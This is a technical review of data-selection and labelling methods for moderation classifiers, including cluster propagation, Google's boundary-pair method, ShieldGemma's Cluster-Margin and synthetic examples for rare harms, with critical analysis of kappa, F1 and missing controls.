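|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0% | 1% |
| 5% | 9.5% | 5% |
| 20% | 32.0% | 20% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 50% |

The top row is the worrying one for rare harms. In 99 cases out of 100, the representative ad is harmless, so the pipeline labels every violation in the cluster as harmless. In the remaining case, the representative is a violation, so the pipeline flags the whole cluster even though 99% of it is harmless.

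Clusters can be very mixed. *Where LLM Annotators Fail* (2026) measured their purity, the share of items that belong to a cluster's largest class, on five datasets outside moderation. Average purity, weighted by cluster size, was between 63% and 80%, so labeling every item with its cluster's largest class would mislabel 20% to 37% of them. A cluster's most frequent label from the language model matched its largest class in 83% to 88% of clusters on three of the datasets and in 75% to 79% on the other two.

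Those clusters were broad groups, whereas Google spreads labels only to near-duplicates, which should be much purer. The main setting is then the distance at which an image stops counting as a near-duplicate. A shorter distance gives purer groups but spreads each label to fewer images. The similarity measure also has to capture what the policy covers. Two ads can share a photograph while only one has a sexual caption, and an embedding of just the photograph would group them together. Qiao and colleagues found that cross-modal representations, which link data types such as images and text, gave better results than representations of a single type, but they published no numbers for the comparison.

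### Several reviews per cluster

Labeling one item per cluster cannot show whether the cluster contains both violations and harmless items. In *Beyond Linear LLM Invocation* (Hou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the language model therefore labels several randomly chosen items from each cluster. If the share of positive labels is above an upper limit or below a lower one, the whole cluster gets the majority label. Otherwise, the algorithm pools the items from all undecided clusters, clusters them again and repeats the test. After a set number of rounds, the language model labels each remaining item individually.

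Their worked example uses film reviews, which the language model labels as positive or not. The limits are 15% and 85%, and the model reads 101 reviews from each cluster. In one cluster it labels 99.01% of the sample positive, so the rest of the cluster gets that label without being read. In another it labels 80.20% positive, so the algorithm splits the cluster. If the model had read only one representative review from this cluster, there would have been about an 80% chance of the whole cluster being labelled positive, with no sign that about one review in five was not.

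Hou and colleagues also prove a bound on the error. With a large enough sample, the chance that a spread label differs from the one the language model would have given is, with high probability, at most

max(lower limit + ε, 1 − upper limit + ε)

where ε is the tolerated sampling error. With limits of 15% and 85% and an ε of 5%, the bound is 20%. The bound concerns agreement with the language model, so the model's own mistakes come on top.

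Limits like these suit film reviews, where positive and negative are about equally common, but they would be dangerous in moderation. A cluster in which 10% of items are violations would count as entirely harmless. An operator could lower the limit to 1%, but would then need larger samples. At 95% confidence, a sample of 101 items with no violations is still compatible with a true share of nearly 3%, and ruling out 1% takes about 300 items. For the rarest harms, the checks needed to certify a cluster as harmless could use up much of the saving. Even without this problem, the saving varies widely. Hou and colleagues report between 1.28 and 355 times fewer calls to the language model than competing methods, with comparable accuracy.

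They also tested the assumption behind both their method and Google's, that similar items get similar labels. For six questions on two datasets, the probability that two items received the same label fell as the distance between their embeddings grew. It fell more steeply for some questions than for others, so the distance needs to be checked for each policy. A distance that works for nudity may be too large for a policy on misleading claims.

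### Pairs that the model labels differently

The boundary-pair method looks for similar ads that get different labels. Krause and Chang illustrate it with clickbait, which they say makes up less than 1% of ads in production traffic. One round goes as follows.

1. A language model receives a description of clickbait, perhaps with a few examples, and labels a large set of ads as clickbait or benign. It has had no training on the task yet, so it misses many violations.
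2. The system clusters the ads labelled clickbait and, separately, the ads labelled benign.
3. It looks for places where a clickbait cluster and a benign cluster overlap, a sign that the model may be confusing the two.
4. Within each overlap, it finds the ads that lie nearest each other but have different labels, and sends these pairs to human experts. If there are too many, it gives priority to pairs that cover more of the space.
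5. The system splits the experts' labels at random into two sets. One measures how well the model agrees with the experts, and the other fine-tunes the model.

The next round then starts with the fine-tuned model. The process stops when the model either agrees with the experts as well as they agree with each other or stops improving.

A pair is informative whatever the experts decide. Suppose the model labels "Doctors hate this one trick" as clickbait and "One trick doctors recommend for back pain" as benign. If the experts call both clickbait, the model missed a violation. If they call both benign, the model raised a false alarm. If they reverse both labels, the model has the distinction backwards. If they agree with both labels, the pair shows which small difference in wording matters.

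Like uncertainty sampling, the method spends labels near the boundary between the classes, but it needs only yes/no verdicts. This is useful with language models, whose stated confidence may be a poor guide to how often they are right. Taking pairs from different overlaps also adds variety. (Google's ShieldGemma models get a similar mix by combining clusters with uncertainty scores.)

Scoring the pool costs more than in the earlier examples because a language model does it. Krause and Chang write that the process can handle hundreds of billions of examples. At one cent per verdict, 100 billion verdicts would cost $1 billion per round. An operator would need to use a much cheaper model for this step or work from a sample, and Krause and Chang do not explain which Google does.

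### Cohen's kappa

Krause and Chang do not assume that every ad has a correct label, since even policy experts disagree. They therefore measure agreement between labellers with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which two labellers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each assigned "violation" and "harmless" at random in their usual proportions. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

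In this invented example, an expert and a model each label 100 ads.

| | Model: violation | Model: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert: violation | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Expert: harmless | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

They agree on 80 ads, so pₒ is 0.80. By chance, both would choose "violation" 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time and "harmless" 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time, so pₑ is 0.52. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.58. Krause and Chang note that people generally consider values above 0.4 acceptable and above 0.8 exceptionally good.

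Kappa depends heavily on how common violations are. The model in the example catches 75% of violations and wrongly flags about 17% of harmless ads. If those rates stayed the same in traffic with 1% violations, it would agree with the expert slightly more often, on 83% of ads, but kappa would fall to about 0.06. When chance agreement is high, even high observed agreement gives a low kappa, which Delgado and Tibau (2019) call the prevalence paradox in *Why Cohen’s Kappa should be avoided as performance measure in classification*. They also show that a worse classifier can get a higher kappa than a better one on the same data, and advise against using kappa to compare classifiers.

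About 40% of the ads in Google's final expert-labelled sets were violations, so the kappas measured on them do not apply to ordinary traffic. It is hard to predict whether kappa would be higher or lower there, because rarer violations would lower it but ordinary ads are also much easier to judge than pairs chosen for being confusable. This is less of a problem when comparing two models on the same ads, because the share of violations is the same for both and 40% is far from 0% or 100%.

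### What changed with expert labels

Krause and Chang tested two small language models, Gemini Nano-1 (1.8 billion parameters) and Nano-2 (3.25 billion), on two tasks they do not name, one easier and one harder. For comparison, they fine-tuned each model on about 100,000 labels from crowd workers, around 5% of them positive. The boundary-pair versions learned from about 400 expert-labelled ads on the easier task, after six rounds, and about 250 on the harder one, after five. They used another 250 and 150 ads, respectively, for evaluation. The table gives kappa with the experts.

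| Task | Model | Trained on crowd labels | Trained on boundary pairs | Crowd workers themselves | Experts with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 1.8B | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| Easier | 3.25B | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| Harder | 1.8B | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.41 | 0.78 |
| Harder | 3.25B | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.78 |

The larger model improved considerably on both tasks but still fell well short of the experts. After training on boundary pairs, it agreed with the experts almost as well as the crowd workers did. This result is useful for an automatic system, but more modest than one might expect from gains of 55% to 65%.

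The smaller model did no better with boundary pairs than with crowd labels. A few hundred labels may have been as useful to it as 100,000, but it is at least as likely that the model was too weak to learn from either set, particularly on the harder task, where a kappa of 0.13 is barely above chance. An operator training a very small student may not see the larger model's gains.

The evaluation sets are small enough for chance to affect the results. If 40% of the ads violate policy and the model flags about that many, the standard error of kappa is about 0.05 or 0.06 with 250 ads and about 0.08 with 150. The rise of 0.20 on the easier task is probably real. The rise of 0.15 on the harder task is less certain, although testing both models on the same ads would make the comparison more precise than these standard errors imply.

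### The 10,000-fold figure

The 10,000-fold reduction in the title refers to larger models in Google's production systems, for which Krause and Chang publish no data. In the experiments reported here, the number of training labels fell from 100,000 to between 250 and 450, the range given in their summary. That is about a 220- to 400-fold reduction, which they round up to three orders of magnitude, or 1,000-fold.

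The ratio is smaller when all the experts' work is counted. Including the evaluation sets, the experts labelled about 650 ads for the easier task and 400 for the harder one. Krause and Chang describe the training ads as rated by pairs of experts. If two experts rated every ad, they made about 1,300 and 800 judgements, roughly 77 and 125 times fewer than the crowd supplied. Leaving aside the cost of running the models, the method would then save money only if an expert judgement cost less than about 77 to 125 crowd judgements. It probably does, but the saving in money is much smaller than the saving in labels. Needing so few labels may matter more for speed, since a few experts can judge several hundred ads soon after a policy changes.

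The experiment also changed both the labelers and the ads. The baseline used crowd labels on one set of ads, and the new method used expert labels on another.

| | The baseline's ads | Boundary pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd labels | tested | not reported |
| Expert labels | not reported | tested |

Either change could account for much of the improvement. The crowd workers' kappa with the experts was 0.41 on the harder task, so the baseline model learned from labels that the experts often disagreed with. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) also found poor crowd labels on other material, where workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk had a kappa of just 0.07, far below that of language models.

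One of the missing tests, fine-tuning on the crowd's labels for the boundary pairs, would have shown how far selection helps when the labels are poor. It would have needed no new labels, because Krause and Chang had already compared crowd and expert labels on the full set of pairs to measure the quality of the crowd's work. In the other missing test, experts would label about 400 ads from the baseline's set. A random 400 would contain only about 20 violations, so it would be fairer to choose ads whose crowd labels have the same 40:60 ratio as the final expert set.

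The two conditions also differ in that ratio. The baseline models were trained on data with 5% violations and tested on data with about 40%, which could make them flag too few ads. The boundary-pair models were trained and tested on ads chosen by the same process. Part of their advantage may come from this match, and rebalancing the crowd data before training would show how much.

Krause and Chang stress label quality and report that, in their experience, labels need a kappa above 0.8 to outperform crowd data reliably. Their experts reached only 0.78 on the harder task, and the larger model improved anyway, so the figure is better treated as a rule of thumb. It still matters for replacing the experts with a large policy-reading model, which would have to be reliable on the same ads that a smaller model confuses. Google's experiment did not include such a model as a labeller.

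### Violations that never form a pair

Every pair needs an ad that the current model labels as a violation. Suppose the pool contains 600 clickbait ads of a familiar kind and 100 of a new kind. The initial model flags 400 of the familiar ones. The 200 it misses are similar to ads it flags, so many will appear in pairs, and experts will correct their labels. The model labels all 100 ads of the new kind as benign. Because they resemble nothing it flags, they fall in a benign cluster that overlaps with no clickbait cluster, and no expert sees them.

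Further rounds help only if some ads lie between the two groups. As the model improves, it may flag ads a little closer to the new kind, which makes new pairs possible, and the boundary can advance step by step. Without ads in between, the 100 ads can stay hidden in every round. A group of harmless ads that the model flags by mistake can also stay hidden if nothing else benign lies near it.

The evaluation cannot reveal the gap because its ads come from the same pairs as the training ads. Kappa could rise to the experts' level, and the process would then stop and be counted as a success, even though all 100 violations were still labelled benign.

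The cluster-representative method can find some violations that the model misses, because it also collects ads from accounts with past violations. Reviewing ads from an advertiser already caught for one kind of violation could reveal a very different kind. Adding account history to the boundary-pair method would also show experts some ads that the model considers safe. Some of the budget could also go to clusters in which the model has flagged nothing. Violations make up under 1% of traffic, so experts would find very few there. A larger policy-reading model would be better suited to the first review, provided that it doesn't miss the same violations as the smaller model.

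## ShieldGemma: thinning a generated pool before labelling

ShieldGemma is a family of open-weight classifiers from Google that check the prompts people send to a chatbot and the replies it gives. A language model generated most of the training text, so violations were easy to obtain. Human labelling was harder to scale because three raters judged each item sent for labelling. In *ShieldGemma*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) cut a pool of 134,000 items to 15,000 before the raters saw any of it. They selected the items with Cluster-Margin, which combines uncertainty sampling with clustering.

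The classifiers are versions of the Gemma 2 language model with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, which is large for student classifiers. Each reads a policy and an item and answers "Yes" or "No". Its score is the probability of "Yes" relative to "No".

### The pool

| Source | Items |
|---|---|
| Prompts and replies generated from lists of topics and uses | 100,000 |
| New items generated to add variety | 10,000 |
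| New items generated to be more difficult | 10,000 |
| Anthropic's HH-RLHF, an existing set of conversations with an AI assistant | 14,000 |

For the first 100,000 items, the team fixed four harm types (hate speech, dangerous content, sexual content and harassment) and limited the language to English. Google's Gemini model listed topics, subtopics and uses such as emails, tweets and FAQs. A language model then wrote prompts for an even spread of combinations of these, and another wrote replies for half of the items. For the next 20,000, one model criticised batches of existing items and another wrote new ones that followed its suggestions. The team kept only the opening message from half of the HH-RLHF conversations, and only the opening message and reply from the rest.

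The harm type requested from the generator couldn't be used as the label. For example, when asked for hate speech on the topic of chefs, the model wrote a request for a report on how hot-headed and bossy head chefs are. Google's hate speech policy covers protected attributes such as religion and nationality, so this item is probably harmless. The raters decided such cases by majority vote. If each of three raters were wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, the majority would be wrong only 2.8% of the time. But raters tend to make mistakes on the same borderline items, so voting probably reduces errors by less than this.

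At three ratings per item, labelling the selected items took 45,000 judgements, whereas labelling the whole pool would have taken 402,000. Besides saving work, Zeng and colleagues wanted to drop near-duplicates and items that the base model could already classify confidently. Finding rare violations mattered much less here than in OpenAI's pipeline, where it was the main purpose of selection. If 30% of the pool broke a policy, even a perfect selector could raise the share of violations by a factor of only 3.3.

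### Cluster-Margin

*Batch Active Learning at Scale* (Citovsky, DeSalvo and colleagues, 2021) introduces Cluster-Margin for batches so large that plain uncertainty sampling would fill them with similar items. The ShieldGemma version has four steps.

1. BERT, an older and much smaller language model, turns each item into an embedding.
2. A clustering algorithm groups the embeddings. The agglomerative kind starts with every item in its own cluster and keeps merging the two closest clusters. Citovsky and colleagues measure closeness by the average distance between members, and stop when the closest pair is farther apart than a set limit.
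3. Gemma 1, the previous version of the base model, estimates the probability p that an item breaks any of the policies. The algorithm keeps the items with the smallest |p − 0.5|.
4. The algorithm sorts the clusters of these uncertain items from smallest to largest and takes one random item from each in turn. It then returns to the smallest cluster that still has items, and repeats this until the batch is full.

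The clustering runs only once, even if the operator repeats the other steps after each round of labelling. Zeng and colleagues mention this repetition but describe a single cut to 15,000. Using Gemma 1 for the scores avoids the cold start of the original method, which must first train a model on a randomly chosen set of labelled items. The original method also takes its embeddings from the model being trained. BERT's embeddings don't reflect the policies, so the clustering may group a hateful joke with a harmless one because both are jokes.

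The number of uncertain items kept in step 3 largely determines how much the method selects for uncertainty and how much for diversity. Citovsky and colleagues kept 10 times the batch size in their largest experiment and 1.25 times in smaller ones. Zeng and colleagues don't report their number. With their batch size of 15,000, keeping 10 times as many items would have required more than the whole pool, so step 3 would have removed nothing and Cluster-Margin would have been pure diversity sampling. At 1.25 times, step 3 would have kept 18,750 items, and the clusters would only have determined which 3,750 of them to drop.

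### A batch of six

Suppose 12 uncertain items fall into clusters of 8, 3 and 1, and the batch has 6 places. The first pass takes one item from each cluster. The cluster of 1 is now empty, so the second pass takes one more item from each of the other two. The last place goes to the cluster of 3 because it is the smaller of the two.

| Size of cluster | Cluster-Margin | Square-root shares, as at OpenAI | Random draw, on average |
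|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 3.1 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.5 |

A random draw misses the single item half the time, and only 44% of random draws include all three clusters. Cluster-Margin always includes all three here, but an item in the large cluster has only a 1 in 4 chance of selection. That is worthwhile if the eight items are versions of one request, but not if they are different borderline threats that BERT grouped together.

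Starting with the smallest cluster makes little difference when the algorithm completes several passes. But if there are more clusters than places in the batch, the batch fills up before the first pass ends and includes nothing from the largest clusters. Citovsky and colleagues set their distance limit to keep the clusters large enough to avoid this, but Zeng and colleagues don't report the limit they used.

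Cluster-Margin selects isolated items first, while Google Ads' coverage sampling selects them last. In ShieldGemma the labels train a classifier, so an unusual item may be more useful than another familiar one. But an unusual item may also be a failed generation that no real user would write, and Cluster-Margin cannot distinguish these from the useful ones.

### Why some confident items stayed in

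Selecting only items with a small |p − 0.5| would discard Gemma 1's confident mistakes, so Zeng and colleagues also kept "10% of high margin examples", meaning items with scores far from 0.5. This could mean a tenth of all the confident items or a tenth of the selection, and they don't explain how they chose these items.

If it means 1,500 of the 15,000 items, and Gemma 1 misjudges 2% of the items it scores confidently, the raters would find about 30 mistakes. That is few to train on, but the raters' labels would show whether confident scores can be trusted. Choosing confident items purely at random would also give an unbiased estimate of the error rate, although drawing from clusters in turn would bias it. Zeng and colleagues don't report how many confident items Gemma 1 misjudged.

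The slice also guards against a scorer that gives middling scores to the wrong items. If Gemma 1 flags too readily, items scored 0.5 may nearly all be harmless, while the borderline cases score 0.8. Bui, Maifeld-Carucci and Liu (2025), in *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning*, made a handwritten-digit classifier's confidence unreliable by randomly rescaling its raw outputs for each image. Selecting the images with the lowest confidence then led to lower accuracy than their own selection method.

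That method compares an item's score with the labels of items that scored similarly. If only 60% of the labelled items that scored around 0.95 are violations, the gap is 0.35. The method picks items with the largest gap first and uses uncertainty only to break ties. It would target confident items better than a flat 10%, but it first needs labels for some confident items, and sampling by |p − 0.5| alone would supply few or none.

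### A test set from the same selection

Zeng and colleagues split the 15,000 labelled items into 10,500 for training and 4,500 for testing. The raters judged 2,671 of the test items harmless, so about 41% were violations. The share was 3.4% in OpenAI's random samples. For *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) drew prompts at random from a public chatbot demo, and annotators judged 7.22% of a trial batch of 720 to be toxic.

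Like kappa, F1 depends heavily on how common violations are. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 10% of harmless items. Its F1 is 0.82 when 41% of items are violations, 0.52 when 7.22% are, and 0.34 when 3.4% are. The real drop may be smaller because ordinary harmless traffic is probably easier to judge, but we can't tell from the test set how much smaller.

The stronger evidence therefore comes from two outside test sets, the ToxicChat prompts and the public text that OpenAI released with its 2022 classifier. The table gives F1 scores for the 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma, WildGuard (another open moderation model) and GPT-4.

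| Test set | ShieldGemma 9B | WildGuard | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma's own, prompts | 0.828 | 0.779 | 0.810 |
| ShieldGemma's own, replies | 0.753 | 0.656 | 0.713 |
| OpenAI's public text | 0.821 | 0.721 | 0.705 |
| ToxicChat | 0.694 | 0.708 | 0.683 |

Zeng and colleagues conclude that all their models outperform all the baselines, but on ToxicChat, the test set closest to real traffic, WildGuard has a higher F1 than both the 9B ShieldGemma (0.694) and the smallest one (0.704). The comparison slightly favours ShieldGemma, because its F1 figures use the best threshold for each test set, while WildGuard gives only a yes or no. Still, 0.694 on real prompts is respectable for a model trained mainly on generated text.

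None of these results isolates the effect of selection, because Zeng and colleagues never compare Cluster-Margin with random thinning. They chose it because its inventors claimed state-of-the-art results and because it scales to millions of items. The closest to a controlled comparison is with LlamaGuard1, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on about the same amount of data. ShieldGemma 9B's AUPRC averages 10.8 points higher on the two external test sets, but the two classifiers also differ in their base model and training text.

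A proper control would train the same Gemma 2 model on 10,500 items drawn at random from the pool, which would require 31,500 more judgements. Random thinning could do well, because the generator had already spread the pool over topics and harm types. A smaller version with 3,000 items per method would need fewer judgements and would probably show a large difference if there were one.

After labelling, the team expanded the training set by replacing identity terms, such as "Japanese", with others from the same category. The new items kept the original labels, and people removed bad rewrites. This step may also have affected the benchmark results, so a controlled comparison would need to apply it to both training sets.

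### Evidence from other data

The original tests of Cluster-Margin used images. In the largest, Citovsky and colleagues drew on about 9 million images from the Open Images dataset and ran ten rounds of selection with each method. The table shows how many labels Cluster-Margin needed to match each competing method's final performance, as a percentage of the labels that method used.

| Competing method | Batches of 100,000 | Batches of 1 million |
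|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty sampling (margin) | 71% | 37% |
| BADGE, which combines uncertainty and diversity | 66% | 38% |
| CoreSet, which uses diversity alone | 53% | 40% |
| Random sampling | 52% | 35% |

Cluster-Margin's advantage over uncertainty sampling grows with batch size, as expected if redundancy is the main problem. With batches of 5,000 on three smaller image datasets, it beat uncertainty sampling on two and matched it on the third. ShieldGemma's 15,000 items fall between this batch size and the larger ones, where the advantage may be modest.

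The Open Images comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of clustering. Each label records whether an image contains a particular kind of object. Uncertainty sampling chose the most uncertain image-object pairs, while Cluster-Margin chose images and then picked pairs from them at random. Some of the gain could come from that random step.

Citovsky and colleagues support the method with a proof for a related algorithm under idealised conditions. That algorithm reduces the number of labels needed by a factor of about d / log k, where d is the number of embedding dimensions and k is the batch size. For a batch of 15,000 items, log k is about 9.6, so the formula predicts a saving only if the embeddings have fewer than about ten dimensions, and BERT embeddings have hundreds. The data may effectively occupy far fewer dimensions, but nobody has shown that for the ShieldGemma pool.

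A later Google study, *Is margin all you need?* (Bahri, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), found no benefit from the clusters. It compared selection methods on 69 tabular datasets, with batches of 10, 50 and 200. Cluster-Margin did significantly worse than plain uncertainty sampling when clusters averaged 10 items. The two performed similarly at an average of 1.25, because nearly every item had its own cluster and Cluster-Margin picked almost the same items. Bahri and colleagues recommend plain uncertainty sampling for tabular data, and one of them, Afshin Rostamizadeh, had co-written the Cluster-Margin paper.

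These results are compatible with the Open Images ones, because small batches with frequent retraining leave less redundancy for clustering to remove. ShieldGemma cuts its pool to 15,000 in one step, with no retraining, and generated text often repeats itself, so clustering is more likely to help there than on tabular records. But neither the Open Images study nor the tabular one used text, and simply removing near-duplicates and then applying uncertainty sampling might have worked just as well.

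### ShieldGemma 2

The next version moderates images under three policies, on sexual content, dangerous content and violence. *ShieldGemma 2* (Zeng, Kurniawan and colleagues, 2025) doesn't mention Cluster-Margin. Gemini 2 Flash, a policy-reading model, replaced the human raters and labelled the training images from the written policies and a few examples. These labels cost less, so the team could use far more of them. They used about 10,000 generated images per policy and 120,000 images from the web, compared with 10,500 training items for the first version.

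To choose the web images, the team took a large random sample from a collection of about 10 billion, scored each caption with a text safety classifier, and kept images whose captions scored above 0.1 for at least one harm. They then drew the final 120,000 at random from these. This resembles OpenAI's threshold sampler with a much lower threshold, but the classifier scores only the caption, so this step filters out violent images with bland captions before labelling.

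The team also created prompts for borderline images by looking for cases that the first ShieldGemma misclassified, using a much larger Gemini-based model as the judge. Unlike |p − 0.5|, this method finds confident mistakes directly, if the judge is right. It takes more compute because the larger model has to judge every candidate.

The team reported results with and without this step, which it did not do for Cluster-Margin. Adding the borderline data raised F1 from 91.3% to 93.7% for dangerous content and from 82.3% to 85.0% for violence, and left it at 88.6% for sexual content. With about 500 test images per policy, the gains amount to a net change of roughly 16 verdicts for dangerous content and 12 for violence. The model without the borderline data was also trained on fewer examples, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of choosing these examples from the effect of having more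 of them.

These test images also came from Google's own generator. F1 for sexual content was 64.2% on UnsafeBench, an outside set that the team relabelled under its own policies, compared with 88.6% on the internal set. Google acknowledges in its *ShieldGemma model card* that the training and evaluation data may not represent real-world conditions.

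## Generating examples of harms that traffic rarely contains

Google generated most of ShieldGemma's pool, but an operator with plenty of traffic can usually label real text instead, except for harms that the traffic hardly contains. Suppose a harm occurs once in 10 million items. A pool of 1 million items has only about a 10% chance of containing an example, so no selection rule can help much. A pool of 100 million would contain about ten examples, and scoring it would cost $1,000 at the invented price used earlier. But the student would probably score all ten near 0, as in any cold start.

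Generation can supply examples of violations that the pool lacks. Someone names the missing kind of violation, a language model writes examples of it, and a labeller judges them before the student trains on them. Operators use generated text during a cold start, to add examples to a category that stays rare after several rounds of selection, and to correct false cues, which are features (often words) that the student wrongly treats as signs of a violation.

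### Cold start, rare categories and false cues

Markov and colleagues used generated text for all of these purposes in OpenAI's 2022 pipeline, and people labelled it. For the cold start, they found few public datasets that covered self-harm or extremely graphic violence, so they had GPT-3 write the first examples from templates with randomly filled slots. In the published self-harm prompt, the narrator is a friend, a young teenage girl, and the act happened last week. The text has to be a forum post with some errors, include the random word "camera" and avoid the phrase "self-harm". With seven such slots and five options for each, a template would produce 78,125 different prompts. The random word pushes the model away from its usual phrasing, and the banned phrase presumably stops the student from relying on that phrase alone. The team used the labelled texts to build the first classifier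 and to train the annotators.

Some subcategories still had very few violations after several rounds of active learning. Markov and colleagues therefore put existing violations into a prompt as examples, asked for more, and sent the results for labelling. People also inspected the texts to avoid amplifying biases. The team calls the improvement nontrivial but gives no figure. The new texts will tend to resemble the examples in the prompt, so this method mostly adds examples of known kinds of violation, not new kinds.

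Contrast pairs address false cues. An early version of OpenAI's classifier labeled the phrase "black women" as hateful with high confidence. The team wrote templates such as "[subject] is selfish" and filled the slot with either a demographic group, which made the sentence hateful, or an object such as a black blanket, which made it harmless. "Selfish" then appears under both labels and no longer predicts hate by itself. The published example addresses only part of the problem because every sentence in it that names a group is still hateful. Correcting the score for "black women" would also require harmless sentences about black women.

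Researchers originally wrote contrast pairs by hand. *People Make Better Edits* (2023) was an early study of using ChatGPT to write them to train detectors of harmful language. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware AI, describes a much larger effort for a classifier that checks prompts to chatbots. For each harmful subcategory, the pipeline generates a harmless twin with the same topic and much of the same vocabulary but a legitimate purpose. The twin of a request for help with arson, for example, might be a fire investigator's question about accelerants. The team keeps each pair together when it divides the data into training and test sets. Otherwise the classifier could score well on the test by recognising a topic it saw in training.

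Generated examples can also teach a classifier a false cue. In an early version of HaloGuard, the team translated only the harmful prompts into other languages. The classifier learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm and flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today". The team fixed this by also translating the harmless counterparts.

### What the generated examples did for OpenAI's classifier

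The earlier comparison of training sets, in which OpenAI's self-harm score rose from 0.063 to 0.621, also shows how the 69,000 synthetic examples affected other categories. Markov and colleagues ran it with and without domain adversarial training. The table gives AUPRC on production traffic for four of the eight categories.

| Category | Public data | Plus synthetic | Plus production labels | Public data, adversarial training | Plus synthetic, adversarial training |
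|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 | 0.491 | 0.476 |
| Threatening hate | 0.393 | 0.570 | 0.851 | 0.643 | 0.577 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 | 0.281 | 0.296 |
| Extremely graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.443 | 0.453 | 0.507 |

With ordinary training, the synthetic examples raised scores for seven of the eight categories and lowered the score for graphic violence. Markov and colleagues attribute the gain for hate to the contrast templates. But with adversarial training, the same examples slightly lowered the hate score and raised the graphic violence score. So neither result reliably predicts how synthetic data will affect another pipeline.

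Chance may explain some of the reversals, because the small validation set may have contained only about nine cases of hate and 14 of graphic violence.

The production labels made a much larger and more consistent difference, raising all eight scores. The synthetic examples could still be useful for a cold start. A self-harm score of 0.086 is poor for a finished classifier, but a random ranking would score below 0.01 at the prevalence found in OpenAI's traffic, so even this classifier could help find real violations to label.

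Adding more generated text made Markov and colleagues' classifier worse. They generated twice as many examples as their labelled training set contained and took the labels from the prompts without checking them. An output counted as a violation if the prompt asked for one or if all the examples in the prompt were violations. They suspect that wrong labels confused the classifier, and point out that earlier studies with better results had started with only a handful of labels. They didn't train on the same texts with checked labels, so some of the decline may have come from the texts themselves.

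### Why the instruction is not a label

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaHate*, show how far a generator's output can depart from its instructions. They asked eight language models to write short monologues by fictional characters about 34 identity groups. Half the prompts asked for the character's negative views and half for positive ones. Removing refusals left 791,283 texts. Six models judged each text, which counted as hate if at least four agreed. Only 13.9% of the texts did.

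If the texts were split evenly between positive and negative prompts, labelling every text from a negative prompt as hate would have marked about 396,000. The judges found 109,788 hateful texts, so at least 72% of those labels would have been wrong by their standard. A negative view is not necessarily hateful, and a prompt that asked directly for hate speech would probably have produced a higher share of hateful texts. That share also varied by generator, from 3.6% for GPT-4o-mini to 18.7% for Llama 3.1 8B, so an operator can't correct the labels with one fixed error rate.

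The judges also make mistakes. Zhang and colleagues had three people label 400 texts, chosen to include both clear and disputed cases, and the judges matched the human majority on 87% of them. The judges matched it on 98% of the 281 texts where all three people agreed, but on only about 61% of the 119 where they disagreed. A student could learn the most from these borderline cases, so a human audit should concentrate on them.

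Refusals cause another kind of label error. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports that a model refused a translation request in Swahili, and that a filter for English refusals accepted the reply as a harmless prompt. The team now compares each output with a set of standard refusals in several languages. It also uses a language model to check every record against the written policy and rewrite those that no longer match it.

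If different models write the safe and unsafe examples, a student could learn to tell the models' writing styles apart instead of learning the policy, even when the labels are correct. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues, 2025) created this risk by using uncensored language models to write unsafe queries and censored ones to write safe queries. Having each model write both classes would reduce the risk.

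### Variations on posts that the classifier finds difficult

With templates, someone has to decide what is missing. Hassan, Sicilia and Alikhani (2024), in *Active Learning for Robust and Representative LLM Generation in Safety-Critical Scenarios*, instead use the student's uncertainty to choose real posts for a generator to imitate. A person does the labelling. Each round has four steps.

1. The student, a small BERT model, scores posts that an algorithm has already grouped into clusters.
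2. The system picks the posts with the highest entropy in each cluster.
3. A person labels these posts.
4. GPT-3.5 writes five variations of each post, which inherit its label, and the student retrains on everything gathered so far.

Hassan and colleagues collected about 14,000 Reddit posts in six classes: self-harm, medical advice, legal advice, financial advice, non-medical emergencies and harmless posts. The advice classes cover questions that they think a general chatbot shouldn't answer, so most of the task is recognising topics. They began with 150 labelled posts and set aside 2,700 for testing. Each selection method then added 100 human labels over five rounds, along with 500 variations.

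Clustering with uncertainty produced 30 training items about emergencies, compared with 12 for random selection. But each selected post comes with five variations, so the difference is probably about five real posts against two, which could easily be chance. A third method, which chose posts to represent the whole pool, selected no emergencies and therefore generated none. The generator only makes variations of selected posts, so the pool must contain at least one example of a harm and the selector must pick it.

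The table gives F1 averaged equally over the six classes. Hassan and colleagues used the cased BERT to select posts, then trained four other models on the same data to see whether they also benefited.

| Model | Random, no variations | Clustered, no variations | Random, with variations | Clustered, with variations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, cased | 43.2 | 49.7 | 63.7 | 66.3 |
| BERT, uncased | 52.7 | 55.8 | 66.0 | 65.6 |
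| RoBERTa | 64.2 | 64.3 | 67.2 | 71.6 |
| DistilBERT, cased | 59.3 | 59.4 | 57.5 | 65.1 |
| DistilBERT, uncased | 40.8 | 50.0 | 65.4 | 70.0 |

On average, the variations added about 12 points with either selection method, while clustered selection added about 4 points with or without them. So generating variations seems to matter more here than choosing the posts well. However, the variations also tripled the training set from 250 items to 750, and the weaker models may just have needed more training. Repeating each of the 100 selected posts six times would have been a useful control.

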